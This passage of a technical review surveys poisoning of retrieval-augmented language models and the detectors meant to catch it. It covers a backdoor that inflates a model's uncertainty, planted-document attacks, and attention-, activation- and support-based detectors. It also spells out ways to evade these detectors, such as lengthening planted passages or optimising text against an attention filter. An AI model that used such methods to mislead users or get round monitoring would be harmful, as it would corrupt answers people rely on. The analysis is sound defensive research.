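P is the model's distribution over the options when the trigger is present. The KL term measures how far P is from equal probabilities, and the cross-entropy term trains the model to keep its original answer. The weight λ balances the two terms. In the example with six options, the KL term is 2.05 when the top option has probability 0.95 and the others have 0.01 each, but 0.004 when the top option has 0.20 and the others have 0.16 each. Training therefore pushes the model toward nearly equal probabilities, even though the top option stays the same.

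Zeng and colleagues used 2,000 training questions, half of them with a trigger, and tested four open models on a different question set. When the trigger was a short piece of text, the attack succeeded on 100% of questions for Qwen2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and on 97.2% for Yi-34B. Any increase in uncertainty counted as a success, however small, so a high rate does not imply a large effect. Accuracy on questions without the trigger stayed close to its original level.

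The backdoor didn't always carry over to new conditions. Its success rate on Mistral-7B fell to 76.8% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and to 57.2% on biomedical questions. On the other three models, the rate stayed at 100% with the reasoning prompt and was high on the biomedical questions.

The attack combines two older ideas: planting backdoors that make image classifiers and other neural networks produce chosen outputs, and attacking the confidence that a network computes from its logits. Obadinma and Zhu credit Galil and El-Yaniv with formulating such confidence attacks, and mention later work by Emde and colleagues on provable guarantees against them. Zeng and colleagues present their attack as the first backdoor aimed at a language model's confidence.

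The prompt attacks published in 2025 need much less access than the backdoor by Zeng and colleagues, which required retraining the model. Bakman and colleagues added one instruction, and Obadinma and Zhu changed a few words. But the backdoor comes closer to attacking the score alone, because its training loss explicitly preserves the answer.

In principle, the same training could produce false confidence if the attacker replaced the equal probabilities with a distribution concentrated on one option. An outsider could also activate the backdoor without access to the prompt by placing the trigger in a document that the system retrieves. Zeng and colleagues tested neither possibility. They put their triggers in the question prompt, and a trigger inside a long passage might work less reliably.

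### Documents optimised against a detector

A limited search found no published attack that optimises a retrieved document against an uncertainty detector. Recent document attacks try to change the model's answer instead. *CamoDocs* (2026), for example, plants text that steers a model towards a chosen wrong answer and uses a coherence filter to keep that text fairly readable. Its targets include Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

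An attacker who wants the model to be confident in a false answer may gain little from targeting the confidence score separately. Suppose the attacker fixes the wording of the answer and searches for the document that makes that wording most probable. The same document also gives the answer its lowest perplexity, because perplexity depends only on the answer's probability and length, so the attack already targets any detector that relies on the answer's perplexity.

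Targeting the confidence score separately could matter more when the poisoned document produces the target answer only some of the time, or when the detector uses the model's stated confidence or internal states. The attacker would look for a document that produces the target answer and also keeps the uncertainty score U below the operating threshold. This is harder than a normal poisoning attack because the attacker has to know or guess which detector the system uses, and the document must still rank high enough for the retriever to return it.

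False doubt may be easier to create with a document. In the earlier example, a half-successful attack raised the entropy sevenfold in a model that answers correctly without the document. If the correct answer remains slightly more likely than the false one, a poisoning benchmark that grades only the most likely answer would count the attack as a failure, even though the detector may now flag that correct answer.

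## Detectors that read the model's internal states

A model can assign as much confidence to an answer based on two planted documents as to one based on five genuine documents. If all the sampled answers agree and the token probabilities are high in both cases, uncertainty scores won't separate the two. The calculations behind the answers may still differ, so some detectors use the model's attention weights, which set how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. Others use its activations, the vectors the model computes for every token at each layer.

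Both require access to the model's internals. An operator who runs an open model can record them, but a company that rents a closed model usually gets only text and perhaps some token probabilities. One workaround is to measure attention in a smaller open model, as Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2025) did in *Through the Stealth Lens*. They used Mistral-7B's attention to remove suspicious passages before GPT-4o answered. Each question came with ten passages, one of them planted by the PoisonedRAG attack. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, the filter reduced the attack success rate from 26.6% to between 9% and 11%, depending on its settings.

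### How D-SCAN measures attention

Ren and colleagues built their detector, D-SCAN, on a pattern they call attention collapse, which they observed in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model spread its attention fairly evenly across five clean passages, but when two of the five were poisoned, its attention concentrated on those two.

D-SCAN first computes an attention density for each document. It adds up the attention from every token t of the answer to every token j of document D_k, then divides by the document's length L_k:

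Attn(D_k) = (1/L_k) × Σ_t Σ_(j in D_k) α_tj

If the total were not divided by the number of tokens, a long document could score highly just because of its length. For example, if two documents each receive a total of 0.3, the one with 100 tokens has a density of 0.003 and the one with 150 tokens has a density of 0.002.

The next step turns the densities into shares that sum to 1, and the third computes the entropy of those shares:

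w_k = Attn(D_k) / Σ_i Attn(D_i)

H_doc = −Σ w_k × log w_k

This is the formula for semantic entropy, with shares of attention in place of shares of meaning. Two cases with five documents show how it behaves:

| Shares of attention | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 1.61 |
| 0.45, 0.45, 0.04, 0.03, 0.03 | 1.06 |

Here a low value is the suspicious one, whereas for semantic entropy it is a high value.

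D-SCAN uses more than this number. It measures the entropy, variance and density of attention over both documents and single tokens, then feeds these features into a linear classifier trained on clean and poisoned examples. In the main test, it computes the features from ten sampled answers per question.

### Results, and a simpler competitor

Ren and colleagues tested D-SCAN on three sets of questions that require several facts: 2Wiki, HotpotQA and Musique. Each test question came in a clean version with five retrieved passages and a poisoned version in which PoisonedRAG texts replaced two of them. They compared D-SCAN with three published detectors and with several language models that they asked directly whether the documents were poisoned. These are the AUROCs:

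| Detector | 2Wiki | HotpotQA | Musique |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-SCAN, ten answers | 0.934 | 0.833 | 0.906 |
| D-SCAN, one answer | 0.874 | 0.801 | 0.881 |
| Asking Qwen2.5-7B | 0.854 | 0.788 | 0.850 |
| ReDeEP | 0.840 | 0.795 | 0.767 |
| RevPRAG | 0.753 | 0.713 | 0.741 |
| HaloScope | 0.656 | 0.688 | 0.806 |

D-SCAN has the highest AUROC on all three sets, but its lead over Qwen2.5-7B is only 0.01 to 0.03 when it uses one answer per question, which is all that most systems generate. Qwen2.5-7B has a higher F1 than the single-answer D-SCAN on all three sets (0.851 against 0.798 on 2Wiki, for example). F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of poisoned cases caught. If Qwen2.5-7B gave only yes-or-no verdicts, its AUROC may also understate how well the same model could do with graded scores. An operator could try Qwen2.5-7B without labelled examples or access to attention.

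Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-30B did much worse at the same task, with AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.57. Ren and colleagues suggest that larger models may trust retrieved text too much. But both models had F1 scores of 0.68 to 0.70, close to the 0.67 that a detector would get by flagging everything when half the cases are poisoned. The models may have given the same verdict nearly every time, which a different prompt could change, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of model size.

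The evidence for attention collapse across documents is also less uniform than the paper's conclusion implies. On 2Wiki, removing the document-level features lowered the AUROC from 0.934 to 0.810, while removing the token-level features lowered it only to 0.862. On HotpotQA, removing the token-level features had the larger effect, lowering the AUROC to 0.746, compared with 0.798 without the document-level features. On Musique, the two losses were almost equal.

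D-SCAN also detected attacks that failed to change the answer, although it did better on successful ones. Detecting failed attacks is useful for finding planted text, but it is a drawback in a hallucination detector because it may flag a correct answer.

### RevPRAG

Tan, Luan and colleagues (2024), in *RevPRAG*, use activations instead of attention. Their detector records the activations at the last token of the prompt, in every layer, just before the model begins its answer. A neural network then converts them into a shorter vector. Training uses groups of three examples: an anchor, a second example of the same class and one of the other class. The loss is

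loss = max(distance to same class − distance to other class + margin, 0)

With a margin of 1, the loss is 0 when an answer is at distance 0.5 from an answer with the same label and 2.0 from one with a different label. If those distances are 1.5 and 1.2, the loss is 1.3, and training reduces it by moving answers with the same label closer together and answers with different labels further apart. RevPRAG then gives a new answer the label of the closest of about 100 labelled examples.

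RevPRAG's two labels cover only correct answers from accurate documents and target answers the model gave after reading planted text, so RevPRAG never has to classify failed attacks or wrong answers that no attack caused.

Tan and colleagues tested RevPRAG on five open models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, using Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO. It caught 97.0% to 99.9% of poisoned answers and wrongly flagged 0.1% to 7.0% of correct ones. For Llama3-8B on HotpotQA, it caught 97.3% and wrongly flagged 1.7%, which implies an AUROC above 0.95. Ren and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.713 on the same question set.

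The number of planted texts can't explain such a gap. When Tan and colleagues planted two texts among five documents, as Ren and colleagues did, RevPRAG still caught 97% or more of the poisoned answers from all three models in that test. The choice of cases probably matters more. D-SCAN's test includes failed attacks and apparently also clean prompts that led to wrong answers. Each question also appears in both a clean and a poisoned version, so a detector can't use the question's subject to tell them apart.

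The implementation may have differed too. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, found no public code for RevPRAG, so Ren and colleagues may have had to rebuild it, and they don't say how they trained it.

There is also a sign that the original test was easy. Tan and colleagues compared RevPRAG with a classifier based on RoBERTa, a small language model, which judged only the retrieved text:

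| Llama3-8B: poisoned answers caught / false alarms | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| RevPRAG | 98.6% / 0.9% | 97.3% / 1.7% | 97.8% / 1.1% |
| RoBERTa, text only | 97.7% / 6.3% | 95.6% / 1.8% | 94.6% / 7.0% |

RevPRAG raised fewer false alarms on all three sets, though by only 0.1 points on HotpotQA. But if a classifier can recognise about 95% of the poisoned cases from the text alone, the model's activations may mostly carry the same information about how the planted text reads, rather than a separate sign that the model has been misled.

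### Detectors built for unsupported answers

ReDeEP has a different purpose. It looks for answers that the retrieved text doesn't support, and it does so by separating what the model takes from its documents from what it takes from memory. Wang (2025), in *SEReDeEP*, describes its two measurements:

- The external context score E is the similarity between the model's internal vector for the current token and the average vector of the context tokens that receive the most attention. It is high when the model draws on the documents.
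- The parametric knowledge score P measures how much the model's feed-forward layers, which are thought to store facts from training, change the predicted next token. It is high when the model draws on memory.

A regression combines them, summed over selected layers and attention heads and averaged over the answer's tokens:

hallucination score = α × P − β × E

With α = β = 1 and invented values for P and E, an answer copied from the documents (P = 0.1, E = 0.8) scores −0.7, and one from memory (P = 0.6, E = 0.3) scores 0.3. If the model copies "John Williams" from a planted passage, that answer should also score about −0.7, because it is faithful to the text. ReDeEP should therefore rate many poisoned answers as safe when used as designed.

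That makes its AUROC of 0.840 on 2Wiki surprising. One possible explanation is that Ren and colleagues refitted the regression on clean and poisoned examples. The weights could then have changed sign, so that heavy use of the documents counted as a warning. They don't report whether they refitted it. The same doubt applies to HaloScope, a hallucination detector that learns from unlabelled model outputs and was not built to find planted text.

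Wang modifies ReDeEP with semantic entropy probes, small classifiers that predict from the model's activations whether its semantic entropy would be high or low. This takes much less computation than sampling repeated answers, but a probe trained to predict semantic entropy will also tend to reproduce its errors. When a planted document makes all the samples agree on a falsehood, even a perfectly accurate probe would predict low entropy, and the falsehood would be marked as safe. Access to activations therefore helps against poisoned documents only if the detector is trained to predict something other than uncertainty.

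### Probes trained on right and wrong answers

Zhou and colleagues trained probes to predict directly whether an answer was correct. Each probe is a logistic regression, which weights the numbers in an activation vector and converts the total into a probability. They tried the vector for the answer's last token, for the words that state the answer, for the most or least uncertain token, and averages over several tokens. These are the AUROCs for the last-token probe and two uncertainty scores:

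| Model | Score | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fanar1-9b | Mean log-probability | 0.597 | 0.774 | 0.757 |
| | P(True) | 0.530 | 0.672 | 0.635 |
| | Last-token probe | 0.706 | 0.739 | 0.790 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mean log-probability | 0.591 | 0.774 | 0.635 |
| | P(True) | 0.537 | 0.736 | 0.664 |
| | Last-token probe | 0.794 | 0.812 | 0.703 |
| Gemma3-12B | Mean log-probability | 0.545 | 0.806 | 0.683 |
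| | P(True) | 0.598 | 0.631 | 0.779 |
| | Last-token probe | 0.728 | 0.810 | 0.834 |

The probes that average several tokens sometimes did better, but Zhou and colleagues report only the best of several averages for each case, which favours these probes.

The last-token probe beat log-probability by 0.11 to 0.20 on TruthfulQA, where common misconceptions lead models to give confident wrong answers. On ordinary trivia the probe had little or no advantage, and for Fanar1-9b it did worse. The activations thus seem to contain information about correctness that the output probabilities lack, mostly on questions where uncertainty scores work worst. The comparison isn't entirely equal, because the probe learns from labelled answers, which log-probability doesn't need.

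None of these questions came with poisoned documents, and Zhou and colleagues describe their experiment as a test of models that answer from memory. A false passage in the prompt might affect the activations differently from a misconception learned in training. A probe might detect the conflict between the passage and the true answer if the model learned that answer in training, but otherwise there may be nothing to detect. To test this, researchers would train the probe on clean questions and apply it to poisoned ones, separating facts the model learned in training from facts it didn't.

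### Honest evidence can concentrate attention too

Suppose one unpoisoned passage names Lalo Schifrin and the other four discuss the television series without naming a composer. If the first passage gets 70% of the attention and each of the others gets 7.5%, the entropy is 1.03, slightly below the 1.06 of the poisoned example. A detector that used only document entropy would rate the unpoisoned case as more suspicious.

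The opposite error is also possible. If all five passages are planted and make the same claim, attention may spread evenly across them and bring the entropy back to 1.61. PoisonedRAG reached its 97% success rate in almost this situation.

D-SCAN's results don't show how often an unpoisoned passage would cause a false alarm on simple questions. The questions in its three sets each require several facts, so the unpoisoned evidence usually lies in more than one passage. A simple question, such as who wrote a theme song, may have only one useful passage.

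The closest test comes from Choudhary and colleagues, whose Attention-Variance Filter (AV Filter) works on a similar principle. It computes each passage's share of attention and the variance of those shares. While the variance is above a threshold, the filter removes the passage with the highest share and recomputes both, up to a fixed number of removals. The standard threshold is 26.2, with shares in percent. In a set of ten passages where nine receive equal attention, the variance reaches that level when the tenth draws about 25%, which a useful, unpoisoned passage could easily do.

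Choudhary and colleagues assume that at least two honest passages support the right answer, and they warn that the filter may remove the honest evidence if very few passages contain it. They chose a low threshold, one standard deviation above the average for clean sets, because losing an honest passage often does little harm. But even without an attack, the filter lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on RealtimeQA from 69.8% to between 61.6% and 63.0%. In a survey of 21 published evaluations, Kumar and Sahaym list false-positive rates of 5% to 45% for this filter.

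Choudhary and colleagues compared a clean and a poisoned set for the same question, and the poisoned set had the higher variance in 78% of successful attacks on average. A deployed detector has a harder task because it receives only one set and must determine whether that set's variance is high for that question.

### Learning the style of one attack

A trained detector may learn to recognize how the researchers made their planted text instead of what poisoning does to the model. Kumar and Sahaym found that the clean passages in D-SCAN's data were all 100 words long, while the planted ones ran from 119 to 162 words. Word count alone separated them with an AUROC of 0.999, higher than D-SCAN's own results.

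This doesn't prove that D-SCAN depends on length. Dividing attention by length even works slightly against it: if two planted passages of 140 words and three clean ones of 100 words receive equal total attention, the document entropy falls only from 1.61 to 1.60. But features computed over single tokens also change with prompt length, and a classifier can learn to use that. Kumar and Sahaym did not run D-SCAN themselves. Repeating the test with planted passages of exactly 100 words would show whether D-SCAN depends on length.

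Their experiments on other detectors show how much such a difference can matter. They trained a classifier on each document's text and on how the document compared with the rest of the retrieved set. It caught every planted medical text at first, but after they padded those texts to normal length with shuffled words, it missed 98.6% of them at the same threshold.

Whether a detector trained on one attack can catch another is also largely untested. All of D-SCAN's reported experiments use PoisonedRAG. Tan and colleagues tested RevPRAG on three ways of generating planted text and caught at least 96% of poisoned answers with each, but they don't report training on one attack and testing on another. They suggest collecting new training data when a new attack appears, which helps only after someone has noticed the attack. They also added spelling and grammar errors to half of the clean texts,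 and detection barely changed. This makes it less likely that RevPRAG just relies on polished writing as a signal, but they didn't alter the planted texts in that test.

### Attacks designed to spread attention

Ren and colleagues report no adaptive attack on D-SCAN, but its formula appears vulnerable to longer planted documents. If an attacker doubled the length of both planted documents without drawing more attention to them, their densities would halve, and the entropy in the 0.45, 0.45 example would rise from 1.06 to 1.24. The versions of the AV Filter that count only the five or ten most attended tokens of each passage avoid this problem.

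Choudhary and colleagues attacked their own filter. They optimised a planted passage to make the target answer likely while keeping the variance of attention low. These goals conflict, because the words that state the target answer also attract attention, and removing them weakens the attack. The attack still succeeded on up to 35% of questions. It required full access to the model and the other passages, and up to 10,000 seconds (almost three hours) of computing per question. The success rates are rough because the test used only 20 questions per dataset.

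*InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a later attack that needs only a model's public interface. On Natural Questions, it got past the AV Filter in 90.4% of cases and had an attack success rate of 72.3%, compared with at most 51.6% and 16.7% for earlier attacks. Operators therefore can't rely on keeping a model's attention weights secret to protect a detector that uses them.

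## Detectors that check the answer against the documents

A support checker compares an answer with the retrieved text. It doesn't need the language model's token probabilities, attention weights or activations, so an operator can use it with a closed model. But it measures only whether the answer is faithful to the retrieved text, so a false answer copied from a planted document can pass.

### How support checkers score an answer

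Many support checkers are entailment models, classifiers that take two texts and estimate the probability that the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. To check an answer, the operator supplies a document as the first text and the question with its answer as the second. A passage that names Lalo Schifrin as the composer contradicts "John Williams wrote the theme song", while a passage about the show's cast neither implies nor contradicts it.

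*MiniCheck* (2024) trains small models to check claims that need evidence from several sentences. For the training data, GPT-3.5 split a claim into separate facts. For each fact, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that support it only when combined, then built a document around them. Leaving out one of the sentences produced a document that no longer supported the claim. The best model, with 770 million parameters, matched GPT-4's accuracy on a benchmark of ten human-labelled datasets at about 1/400 of the cost.

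MiniCheck scores a claim c against each document D_j separately and keeps the highest score:

support(c) = max over j of M(D_j, c)

M lies between 0 and 1, and the claim counts as supported if the result is above a threshold, normally 0.5.

*LettuceDetect* (2025) is a classifier that checks tokens instead of whole claims. It was trained on RAGTruth, a collection of retrieval-system answers in which people marked the unsupported parts. It takes the documents, question and answer together, up to 4,096 tokens, and gives each answer token a probability of being unsupported. It joins neighbouring tokens with probabilities above 0.5 into flagged spans, so the user can see which words are in doubt.

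### Why one planted document is enough

Suppose MiniCheck receives the five documents from the opening example. One honest passage names Schifrin, two honest passages name no composer, and two planted passages name Williams. These scores are invented:

| Claim | Names Schifrin | No composer | Planted | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schifrin wrote it | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| Williams wrote it | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

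Both claims pass. Adding honest documents doesn't help, because a new document can never lower the highest score. An attacker therefore needs only one planted document to get a false answer past the checker, even if it takes many more to make the model give that answer.

The rule makes sense in a clean collection, where one good source is enough. MiniCheck also uses a single "unsupported" class for passages that contradict a claim and passages that neither support nor contradict it, because contradictions were rare in its benchmark. Its score therefore doesn't show when an honest passage contradicts the claim. An operator could keep the classes separate and flag any claim that one document supports and another contradicts. This would reveal the conflict but not which document is right, and it would fail whenever no honest document answers the question.

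LettuceDetect processes all the documents at once, so it could in principle react to a conflict between them. RAGTruth's labels cover both statements that contradict the evidence and statements that the evidence doesn't mention. But the answer "John Williams" agrees with one passage and contradicts another, and only a test would show how the classifier scores it.

### Multiplying uncertainty by support

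The correction that Soudani and colleagues propose combines a support checker with an uncertainty score. It also uses the answer that the model gives without documents:

α = k1 × E + k2 × R1 + k3 × R2

corrected uncertainty = (k4 − α) × U

- U is the uncertainty score of the answer given with documents.
- E is the probability that the answer without documents implies the answer with documents. It is close to 1 if retrieval left the answer unchanged.
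- R1 measures how well the documents support the answer given without them.
- R2 measures how well the documents support the answer given with them.
- k1 to k4 are weights. The researchers chose them on 300 validation questions per dataset, both to satisfy their axioms and to raise the AUROC.

When MiniCheck or an entailment model checks support, the weights are 0.05, 0.05, 0.90 and 1.20, so the correction depends mostly on R2. The AUROC fell when the researchers reduced k3.

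The MiniCheck version raised the AUROC of semantic entropy on unpoisoned collections. For Llama2-chat 7B with documents retrieved by Contriever, it rose from 0.67 to 0.76 on NQ-open, from 0.73 to 0.80 on TriviaQA and from 0.64 to 0.72 on PopQA.

The following case drops the researchers' assumption that the documents are true and consistent, so it is a consequence of their formula and not something they found. Suppose every retrieved document names Williams, and the model answers "Lalo Schifrin" without documents:

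| Answer with the planted documents | E | R1 | R2 | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to Williams: false, but the text supports it | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.20 − 0.90 = 0.30 |
| Stays with Schifrin: true, but the text contradicts it | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.20 − 0.05 = 1.15 |

If both answers had an uncertainty of 0.40, the correction would lower the false answer's to 0.12 and raise the true answer's to 0.46. The false answer would look more suspicious than the true one only if its uncertainty before the correction were almost four times as high, but a successful attack tends to make the false answer less uncertain.

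A mix of genuine and planted documents weakens this effect. If one passage names Schifrin and the checker keeps the highest score, the documents support both answers, and the multipliers are 0.25 for the false answer and 0.20 for the true one. If the checker instead scores all the documents as one text, and the conflict lowers the support for each answer to 0.5, the multipliers are 0.725 and 0.675. In both cases, the ranking depends almost entirely on the original uncertainty scores, so the correction does little harm but doesn't help either.

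### Different scores for supported and unsupported claims

FRANQ, the method from *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval Augmented Generation*, uses support to decide how much weight each uncertainty score gets. It estimates the chance that a claim is true by filling in the formula from the first section:

| Part of the formula | Short answers | Claims in long answers |
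|---|---|---|
| Chance that the claim is faithful | AlignScore, a support checker | AlignScore |
| Truth of a faithful claim | Semantic entropy | Probability with the documents |
| Truth of an unfaithful claim | Sum of eigenvalues | Probability without the documents |

FRANQ runs the same claim wording through the model again with the documents removed to get the probability without them, a score called Parametric Knowledge. A calibration step then converts each raw score into a probability that the claim is true, using separate sets of labelled examples for faithful and unfaithful claims.

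The researchers tested short answers from four open models of 3 to 12 billion parameters on Natural Questions, PopQA, TriviaQA and SimpleQA, with 1,000 test questions from each. The table gives the average prediction rejection ratio (PRR), where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect:

| Model | FRANQ | Semantic entropy | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 0.541 | 0.525 | 0.525 (semantic entropy) |
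| Falcon 3B | 0.477 | 0.278 | 0.464 (degree) |
| Llama 8B | 0.540 | 0.519 | 0.532 (similarity of wording) |
| Gemma 12B | 0.283 | 0.261 | 0.301 (trained classifier) |

FRANQ had the highest PRR for three models, but by less than 0.02. Its main advantage is consistency, since the best competitor differs for each model. On long answers, it beat the competing methods for three of four models. However, those answers came from only 76 questions, and about 5% to 6% of their claims were false.

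In its standard form, FRANQ should pass a planted claim. If all the sampled answers name Williams, the semantic entropy is 0, which calibration on clean data turns into a high probability of truth. With the 95% probability of faithfulness from the first section's example, the overall estimate is also high. The same happens with long answers, because the planted text also raises the claim's probability given the documents. The claim's probability without the documents could reveal the problem, but FRANQ uses it only for the possibility that the claim is unfaithful, which has a weight of 5% here.

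In another test, GPT-4o rewrote half of the retrieved passages to include plausible errors, such as wrong dates or people, and Llama 3B answered from the resulting text. AlignScore's PRR fell to −0.03, about the same as random ranking. Parametric Knowledge was the best score for faithful claims in this setting, and FRANQ, apparently with that change, reached 0.478. In the Williams example, if the claim has a low probability without the documents and the calibration converts this into a 30% chance of truth, the overall estimate falls to at most 0.34, low enough to be flagged at a reasonable threshold.

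However, an operator would have to make this change before knowing whether the collection contains false text. A trained classifier that used the same three scores as FRANQ did about as well, at 0.471, so the benefit seems to come from the evidence from the model's memory, not the formula.

Semantic entropy still had a PRR of 0.447 in this test, compared with 0.525 when the passages were unaltered. This suggests that uncertainty scores can remain useful when the passages contain false text. But the test was milder than a poisoning attack because the rewrites didn't push one target answer, so different passages could contain different errors and make the sampled answers disagree.

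### An attack that support checkers can detect

Some attackers want a bad answer but don't care which one. The documents may not support that answer, so a support checker has a chance of catching it. In *Confundo*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, to write planted texts for several aims, including this one. The training rewarded texts that retrievers rank highly, that change another model's answer, and that still work if the user rewords the question or the system splits the document into pieces.

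The attack was tested on questions from RAGTruth, with one short planted text per question. An attack counted as successful if LettuceDetect judged the response to be a hallucination and the response did not contain the correct answer. The success rate rose from 6% to 98% on Qwen3-8B and from 2% to 95% on Llama3-8B. In one example, the system gave an irrelevant reply to a question about folding a quilt.

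Hu and colleagues don't specify whether LettuceDetect received the planted text together with the honest passages. If it did, these figures would be close to detection rates. If it received only the honest passages, it would have flagged answers copied from the planted text, but a deployed checker might pass the same answers because it receives everything the model received, including the planted text. LettuceDetect was also trained on RAGTruth, so it may do worse on other material.

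When the attacker chose a specific false answer, the same method succeeded on 88% of questions about Harry Potter with both models. Those answers repeat a claim from the planted text, so a support checker should accept most of them.

### Small changes of wording

Support checkers can also misjudge whether the documents support a claim. In *AdvERSEM*, Dhole, Chandradevan and Agichtein (2025) represented each claim as a graph of its meaning, changed one feature at a time and automatically checked whether the evidence supported the new version. Many of the models they tested as support checkers were not robust to these small changes, which can include hedging. Training on the altered claims made the checkers more accurate and more robust.

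Someone who plants a document controls the answer's wording only indirectly, because the language model writes the answer. But models often copy phrases from their documents, so a carefully worded passage could affect the checker too. If a planted passage leads the model to phrase a true answer unusually, the checker may also flag that answer as unsupported.

Success rates for rewording attacks call for some caution because a rewrite may change the claim's meaning. Cen (2026) found in *AtomEval* that stronger language models don't necessarily write more effective attacks on fact checkers when the evaluation also tests whether the rewritten claims are valid.

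### Comparing the documents with the model's memory

A support checker does not test whether the documents are true, so testing them requires other evidence, such as the model's memory. An operator can ask the model each question with and without the documents and flag the answers that change. This can work for facts the model learned in training, but it also flags the many answers that changed because retrieval corrected them.

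A finer comparison measures how much each sentence of an answer depends on the documents. Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, scores a finished answer twice, using a model that need not be the one that wrote it:

gap = mean log-probability with documents − mean log-probability without documents

Removing the evidence should make a supported sentence less probable, so the method treats a small drop as a sign that the sentence is unsupported. Bouke tested this on 600 RAGTruth answers, using six open models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters as scorers. The method detected unsupported sentences with an AUROC of 0.717 to 0.745. With the smallest scorer, it used about 1/47 of the computation needed to have a 14-billion-parameter model judge each sentence, but the larger model was more accurate. The method was weakest on short-answer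 questions, which the scorer can often answer from memory.

Planted documents can give a false answer a larger gap than the true one. Suppose each name is a single token, and planted documents raise the probability of the false answer, "John Williams", from 0.2 to 0.95. The gap is then 1.56, and the claim looks well supported. If the model already remembers the true answer, "Lalo Schifrin", an honest document might raise its probability only from 0.6 to 0.7. That gap is 0.15, so the true answer looks more suspicious. An operator could reverse the rule and treat a large gap as suspicious, but that would flag every useful fact the model didn't already know.

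Bouke's method also removes one passage at a time and reports the passage whose removal lowers the sentence's probability most. With a single planted document, this could lead a human reviewer to the source of the false claim. It works less well with two copies of the claim, because the remaining copy keeps the probability high. In the same example, if removing one copy lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.85, the log-probability falls by just 0.11.

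### Answering from each document separately

The model can also answer from one document at a time, so that each answer depends on different evidence. In the opening example, it would answer "John Williams" from each of the two planted passages, "Lalo Schifrin" from one honest passage, and give no answer from the other two. The entropy over the three answers that name someone is 0.64, even if the model names Williams every time it reads all five documents together. Reading the documents separately also prevents a planted correction from discrediting an honest passage, because the two are never in the same prompt.

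The entropy shows that there is a conflict but not which answer is correct. A majority vote would still pick Williams, two to one, and if no unpoisoned passage names a composer, the entropy is 0.

RobustRAG is a defence that has the model examine each passage separately before the system produces a final answer. *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (Kim, Lee and Koo, 2025) tested it with Google's Gemini on Natural Questions, using four planted passages for every genuine one. RobustRAG reduced the attack success rate only from 89% to 69%. This is a hard test for any method that relies on agreement, because the planted passages far outnumber the genuine ones.

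Their defence, RAGDefender, reduced the rate to 2% without any extra language model calls. It relies on planted passages resembling one another, so it estimates how many there are and removes the most similar ones. For simple questions, it bases this estimate on the size of one of two clusters. By that formula, it removes at least one passage even when none were planted. Honest passages about the same event can also resemble one another, especially if several news sites reprint one report.

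### Why a genuine update looks the same

Suppose a model's training data ended when OPEC had 14 members, and the retriever now returns a true report that it has 15. The model changes its answer from 14 to 15. Every comparison described above gives the same result as it does for a planted passage that changes "Lalo Schifrin" to "John Williams":

| Check | False answer from a planted document | True answer from a genuine update |
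|---|---|---|
| Do the new documents support the answer? | Yes | Yes |
| Did the answer change when the system added documents? | Yes | Yes |
| Probability without documents | Low | Low |
| Gap between the probabilities with and without documents | Large | Large |
| Do older documents give another answer? | Yes, if retrieved | Yes, if retrieved |
| Multiplier in the correction formula | 0.30 | 0.30 |

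The last row assumes that the retriever returns only the new documents. Soudani and colleagues' formula is designed to reduce uncertainty in the second column, where retrieval replaces a wrong answer with a right one. But E, R1 and R2 have the same values in both columns, so any weights that reduce uncertainty for the update also reduce it for the planted falsehood. For the same reason, any alarm based on the model's memory that catches the planted falsehood also flags the update.

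The kind of fact is a clue, since the composer of an old theme song doesn't change but OPEC's membership does. However, CorruptRAG's planted corrections imitate updates, and AuthChain adds made-up recent dates and endorsements, so dates and endorsements inside a document are weak evidence. An operator would need information the attacker can't write, such as the system's own record of who added the document, or confirmation from a source the attacker doesn't control.

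## Choosing the attacks, controls and labels for a comparison

Before comparing detectors, researchers have to decide whether the detectors should find wrong answers or tampered documents. The choice matters whenever an attack fails. If the prompt contains two planted passages but the model still gives the correct answer, "Lalo Schifrin", a detector of tampering should raise an alarm, but a detector of wrong answers should not.

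The result of a comparison can depend on whether detectors are scored on finding wrong answers or on finding poisoned cases. Suppose a system answers 100 questions from clean documents and gets 90 right. It then answers the same questions from poisoned documents, giving the attacker's wrong answer to 60 and the correct answer to the other 40. A detector that flags exactly the wrong answers catches 60% of the poisoned cases and flags 10% of the clean ones, so its AUROC for poisoning is 0.75. A detector that flags exactly the poisoned cases has an AUROC of 0.77 for wrong answers, because it misses the 10 clean errors and flags 40 right answers. Each detector would score 1.0 on its own task, so a study that compares semantic entropy, designed to find errors, with D-SCAN, designed to find planted text, should report results for both tasks.

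### Four labels for every answer

Researchers can grade the same answers against several targets if they record four things about each one:

| Answer to the Mission: Impossible question | Correct | Supported by a document | Planted text in the prompt | Target answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Lalo Schifrin" | Yes | Yes | No | No | Ordinary right answer |
| "Lalo Schifrin" | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Resisted attack |
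| "John Williams" | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Successful attack |
| "Henry Mancini" | No | No | Yes | No | Wrong answer, but not the target |
| "John Williams" | No | No | No | Yes | Ordinary error that matches the target |

The first label defines the cases for a detector of wrong answers, the second for a support checker, and the third for a detector of tampering. The fourth separates successful attacks from other errors. The last row is a baseline, because a model sometimes gives the target answer without an attack.

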